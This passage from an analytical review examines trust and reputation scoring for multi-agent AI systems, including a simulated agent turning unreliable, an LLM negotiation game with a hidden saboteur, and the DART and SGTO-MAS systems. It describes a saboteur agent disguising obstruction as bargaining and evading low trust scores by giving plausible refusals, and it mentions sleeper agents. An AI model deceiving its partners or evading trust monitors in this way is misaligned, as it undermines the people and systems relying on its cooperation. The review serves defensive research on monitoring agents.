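With *C* = 1 and a factual score of 0.5, the behaviour score loses half its value. With *C* = 0 it doesn't change. The system then takes a weighted power mean of the five discounted scores *T*1 to *T*5:

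combined score = (*w*1 × *T*1ᵖ + … + *w*5 × *T*5ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The weights *w* add up to 1, and the exponent *p* is negative (−6 in the simulation), so small scores dominate the sum. If four scores are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.78, but their power mean with equal weights is only 0.39. With five equal weights and *p* = −6, the combined score is at most 1.31 times the lowest score. The system also gives more weight to whichever kind of failure has recently caused the most harm, which can bring the combined score even closer to the score for that failure.

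The combined score has to meet the tool's threshold, and a tool can also have minimums for particular scores, such as factual reliability for a tool that edits medical records.

Nipu and colleagues tested the scheme on one simulated agent, averaging over 400 runs. For the first 80 steps, the agent passed each type of check about 90% of the time. It then passed only 30% of its factual checks but still passed 93% of its behaviour checks. With a forgetting factor of 0.985, a penalty weight of 3 and a permission threshold of 0.55, the agent lost its permission after 3.1 steps on average. A system that checked only behaviour would have let it keep the permission.

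The factual score alone cannot fall that fast. At a pass rate of 90%, its safe count settles at 0.9/0.015 = 60 and its unsafe count at 3 × 0.1/0.015 = 20, which gives a score of 0.75. After the change, each step adds on average 0.3 to the safe count and 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 to the unsafe count:

| Steps after the change | Safe count | Unsafe count | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 0.75 |
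| 1 | 59.4 | 21.8 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 58.8 | 23.6 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 0.70 |

Even three failed checks in a row would lower the score only to 0.67. Reaching 0.55 would take about 14 steps, or about 10 if the agent started with very little evidence and its counts had not yet filled up by step 80.

The combined score must therefore have been close to 0.55 before the agent changed. Nipu and colleagues do not report how strongly the scores depended on one another, but one plausible set of assumptions reproduces the speed: the other four scores depend fully on the factual score and not on each other, and all five have equal weight. With every score at 0.75, the discount lowers the other four to 0.56, and the combined score is 0.58. When the factual score reaches 0.70, the other four fall to about 0.53 and the combined score to 0.54, just below the threshold. With dependencies half as strong,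 the combined score would start at 0.67 and still be about 0.65 after three steps.

A combined score that starts so close to the threshold will also fall below it by chance. In this example, an honest agent loses its permission whenever its factual score is below 0.71. At a pass rate of 90%, that score averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the agent would lose its permission roughly a quarter of the time. Random changes in the other four scores would make this more frequent. The study doesn't report how often honest agents lost their permission, and without that figure we can learn little about how useful the system is from a delay of 3.1 steps.

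The simulation used no language model. It replaced the audits with random numbers that had fixed probabilities, so it assumes that a check can distinguish reliable facts from unreliable ones. The factual check would also not detect a sleeper agent before it attacks if the agent's facts stay correct until then. Nipu and colleagues also confirmed that their long-run formula matched the simulated scores to within 0.007 and that the bounds on the combined score held in 20,000 random cases. Both results follow from their proofs, so they verify the calculations but are not evidence about agents.

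### When correct trust does not lead to agreement

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* tested whether language models use trust scores well once they have them. In each game, five parties negotiate over a project such as a permit scheme for freight hubs. They must choose one of four options on each of five issues, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private preferences and a minimum it needs from a deal. One party secretly wants the talks to fail and has to disguise its obstruction as ordinary bargaining.

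A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's, so the four honest parties can pass one without the saboteur only if all of them accept it. Each game has 7 to 10 deals that meet all four honest parties' minimums. The same parties played 20 games of up to 15 rounds each, and the researchers repeated this series ten times for each condition. Two of the honest parties had instructions to bargain hard in one set of games, and only one did in the other.

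After each game, the program converts the model's counts of positive and negative events for each party into shares that add up to 1, so each game with any evidence contributes the same amount. Positive and negative events have equal weight. The Beta score uses a forgetting factor of 0.9 and fixed starting counts of 1 and 1. For example, three positive events and one negative event in the first game give a score of (0.75 + 1)/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.58.

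In this study, an honest agent detects the saboteur if it gives the saboteur a lower score than every honest party. In the games with two hard bargainers, the Beta scores met this standard in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate was lower with the non-reasoning version of Grok, at 74.4% when agents received no advice on using the scores.

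For the two main models, the Beta method was more dependable than either alternative, though not always the most accurate. One alternative asked the models to rate five specified kinds of behaviour, and the other let them choose their own criteria. When Grok's agents chose their own criteria, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56 in one condition, while the more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant refusal as a sign of reliability. Under the Beta method, the scores given by the two roles differed by at most 0.06 for any model, probably because all the agents used the same definition of good and bad conduct.

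It is easier to detect a saboteur by ranking the parties' scores than by applying a fixed threshold. The honest parties' Beta scores averaged 0.75 to 0.80, and the saboteur's averaged 0.42 to 0.51. An isolation threshold of 0.3 would usually have left the saboteur in the group. A threshold of 0.81, which under equal weighting is equivalent to a threshold of 0.3 with a penalty weight of 10, would usually have removed the honest parties as well. The saboteur's score stayed near the middle because the models reported few negative events. They were told that refusing a deal is not bad conduct in itself, and the saboteur gave plausible reasons for its refusals.

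Correct scores by themselves did not produce more deals. The table gives the results for Grok with Beta scores in the games with one hard bargainer. "Advice" means instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting:

| Condition | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores, no advice | 35.5% |
| Beta scores from the games without advice, plus advice | 66.0% |
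| Beta scores and advice throughout | 68.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

In the third row, the agents received the scores that other agents had formed in the games without advice. Because the scores were the same, the improvement from 35.5% to 66.0% must come from using them differently. Advice without informative scores helped much less (last two rows). Scores without advice did not significantly increase the number of deals for either main model in either set of games.

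The gains also depended on the model and the group. In the games with two hard bargainers, scores and advice together raised Grok's rate from 41.5% to 50.5%, but the benefit of the advice was too small to distinguish from chance. In the games with one hard bargainer, Gemini's rate was 36.5% without scores, 45.0% with scores alone and 46.0% with advice. Gemini often mentioned a proposer's high trust score but still rejected the proposal.

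Most failures were near misses: one honest hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected an acceptable deal. The bargainer usually identified the untrustworthy party, but it recognised in fewer than 1% of these cases that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive.

DynaTrust avoids part of this problem because its code applies the scores directly by weighting votes and isolating agents. If a system only shows agents each other's scores, the agents may not act on them.

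### Memory and starting trust in the negotiations

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* also tested how much the Beta scores should forget. The researchers recalculated them from the recorded events with four forgetting factors and averaged the results over models and conditions:

| Forgetting factor γ | Saboteur detected | Honest parties ranked below the saboteur | Gap between honest and saboteur scores |
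|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.30 |

Strong forgetting clearly made detection worse, but the difference between a forgetting factor of 0.9 and no forgetting was small. The saboteur had the same goal in every game, so there was little reason to discard old evidence, and the gap between the scores was widest without forgetting. A sleeper agent that turned harmful in the tenth game would be a better test of forgetting. The recalculation also can't show whether different scores would have changed the negotiations, because the agents had already voted.

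A heavier penalty would hardly have affected these detection rates, because they depend only on how the scores rank, and the penalty barely changes that ranking.

The researchers also varied the starting trust, but only for Grok's free-choice scores, which use a moving average instead of Beta counts. Agents that started with a trust of 0.1 in everyone detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often than agents that started at 0.9. About the same share of games ended in a deal (51.5% and 53.5%). High initial trust delayed detection without clearly helping the negotiations.

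### Reputation scores without Beta counts

Some systems replace the Beta counts with a moving average, which needs only the previous score and the latest result. Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, use one to assign tasks to agents and record the reputations on a blockchain. Their update is

new reputation = *η* × old reputation + (1 − *η*) × (performance − *κ* × lifetime failure rate − *μ* × recent anomaly rate)

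Here *η* sets how much of the old score remains, and *κ* and *μ* set the size of the extra penalties. A failure lowers the reputation in three ways, by reducing the performance score and raising both rates. As in the Beta method, a failure has less effect on an agent with a long record. One failure after nine successes brings the lifetime failure rate to 10%, but one after 999 successes brings it to only 0.1%. The recent anomaly rate covers a fixed number of recent tasks, so it still rises when an agent with a long record turns harmful.

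Kumal and colleagues tested DART with 19 agents on 150 tasks, such as querying databases and operating a computer, and ran each version five times. Assigning tasks by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.1%, and adding reputation raised it to 90.4%. Results varied by about two points between runs, so this gain could easily be chance. The full system reached 93.3%, a more convincing gain, but it also balanced workloads, used incentives and looked for anomalies, so the improvement can't be credited to reputation alone.

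The way DART assigns tasks helps explain why reputation had only a small effect. DART picks agents at random, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to a suitability score, and reputation can change that score by at most 1. An agent with a reputation of 0 would still receive at least 1/*e* ≈ 37% as many tasks as an otherwise identical agent with a reputation of 1. Isolating a harmful agent requires a separate rule. In a test with malicious agents, DART contained 99.3% of their outputs, and the system's success rate recovered to 99.8%.

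*SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) also scores each agent with a moving average, taken over its compliance with safety rules minus a penalty for risky behaviour. A moving average doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so the method multiplies the score by 1 − *e*^(−*n*/*s*), where *n* is the number of interactions and *s* is a constant. With *s* = 10, an agent keeps 39% of its score after 5 interactions and 95% after 30. A team could apply the same correction to the Beta mean.

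The system uses these scores to choose a few agents for each query from a pool of 20. Over 500 queries, half of them adversarial, it chose about four agents on average and answered 84.2% of the queries correctly. Using all 20 agents gave 84.0% accuracy and took 50% longer. Without the trust model, the system's decision score fell by 5.9% and its estimated risk rose by 13.3%.

These last two figures are weak evidence for the value of trust. The decision score is calculated partly from trust, so removing trust can change the score even if the answers are no worse. The risk estimate is based on the type of threat assigned to each query, not on harm the agents did. Trust also hardly varied in the experiment, with an average of 0.406 and a minimum of 0.400. Jamshidi fixed the quality rating of the answers at 0.5, so the decision score couldn't reflect whether more trusted agents gave better answers.
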